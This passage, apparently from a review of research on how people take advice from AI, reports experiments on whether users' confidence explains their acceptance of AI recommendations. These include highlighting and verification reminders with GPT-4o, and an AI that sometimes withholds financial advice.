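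*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes the calibration of self-confidence as relatively underexplored. Its measure of calibration was coarse because each participant planned only four events.

### Changing acceptance without changing confidence

Other experiments have changed acceptance by altering the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult questions from the Law School Admission Test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone and rated their confidence before seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for the advice on the law school questions to be right half the time. One group saw plain advice. Others saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, or an argument without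 the final answer.

On the law school questions, highlighting made people more likely to resist bad advice, and so did leaving out the answer. Only the reminder improved the ratio of good advice accepted to bad advice accepted (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several interventions). None of the three interventions improved that ratio for the beans. Participants rated their confidence in each first answer before they saw the altered advice on that question, so a change in initial confidence probably doesn't explain the differences.

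The finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues changed acceptance most clearly among very confident people. The researchers randomly assigned 242 people to an AI that sometimes withheld advice and 213 to one that always gave it. They told the first group that the AI would give recommendations only when its advice would be highly valuable. On two of the first six questions, this group saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two questions, everyone received sound advice, and the researchers measured acceptance by whether people switched to the recommended option.

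| Last two questions | Perceived experts, always advised (55) | Perceived experts, advice sometimes withheld (60) | Others, always advised (158) | Others, advice sometimes withheld (182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence (0–100) | 69.9 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Final answers that were sound | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

Withholding advice raised acceptance by 15 points among perceived experts and lowered it by 5 among everyone else. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016), although the 5-point drop alone could be due to chance.

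Initial confidence hardly changed. The estimated difference between the two effects on confidence was about −1 point, and its p-value of 0.83 implies an interval from roughly −10 to +8. At the rate found in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, even a 10-point fall would explain only about 5 points of the 20-point difference between the effects on acceptance. Confidence in the AI's recommendations doesn't explain the effect either, since among perceived experts it averaged 76.5 with the AI that sometimes withheld advice and 77.7 with the one that always gave it.

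#### What else could have changed acceptance

Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment, because they have to keep reconciling that judgment with the AI's. Perceived experts rated the mental burden of dealing with the AI at 2.14 out of 5 when it sometimes withheld advice and 2.64 when it always gave advice. For everyone else, the rating was 2.81 in both groups.

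The timing fits this explanation. Among perceived experts whose first answers were wrong, acceptance was about the same in both groups before the AI first withheld advice (61% and 57%). Afterwards, it was 67% in the group that sometimes had advice withheld but had fallen to 41% in the group that always got it. Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline more than it raised acceptance.

But the researchers estimate that lower burden raised perceived experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They also measured burden after the last question, so people who had rejected the advice may have remembered it as harder to deal with.

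Disagreement with the advice could also explain the effect. On two questions, the group that always got advice saw a recommendation for a sound option they hadn't chosen. The advice differed from their choices about three times in the first six questions, compared with once in the other group. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that perceived experts who saw more disagreements accepted less advice later, but they could check this in only 55 people. The instructions also differed, but acceptance rates were similar at the start, which suggests that wording alone didn't cause the effect.

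Average confidence was about 70 under both patterns of advice, but the switching rate was 38% under one and 53% under the other. Designers therefore can't predict acceptance from confidence alone, and they may be able to get confident users to take more good advice without making them doubt themselves.

Confidence may still have affected acceptance, since the experiment never tried to change it. Perhaps people who feel sure find contrary advice more tiring, so confidence leads them to reject advice mainly when they receive it often. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both how sure people feel and how often the AI gives advice.
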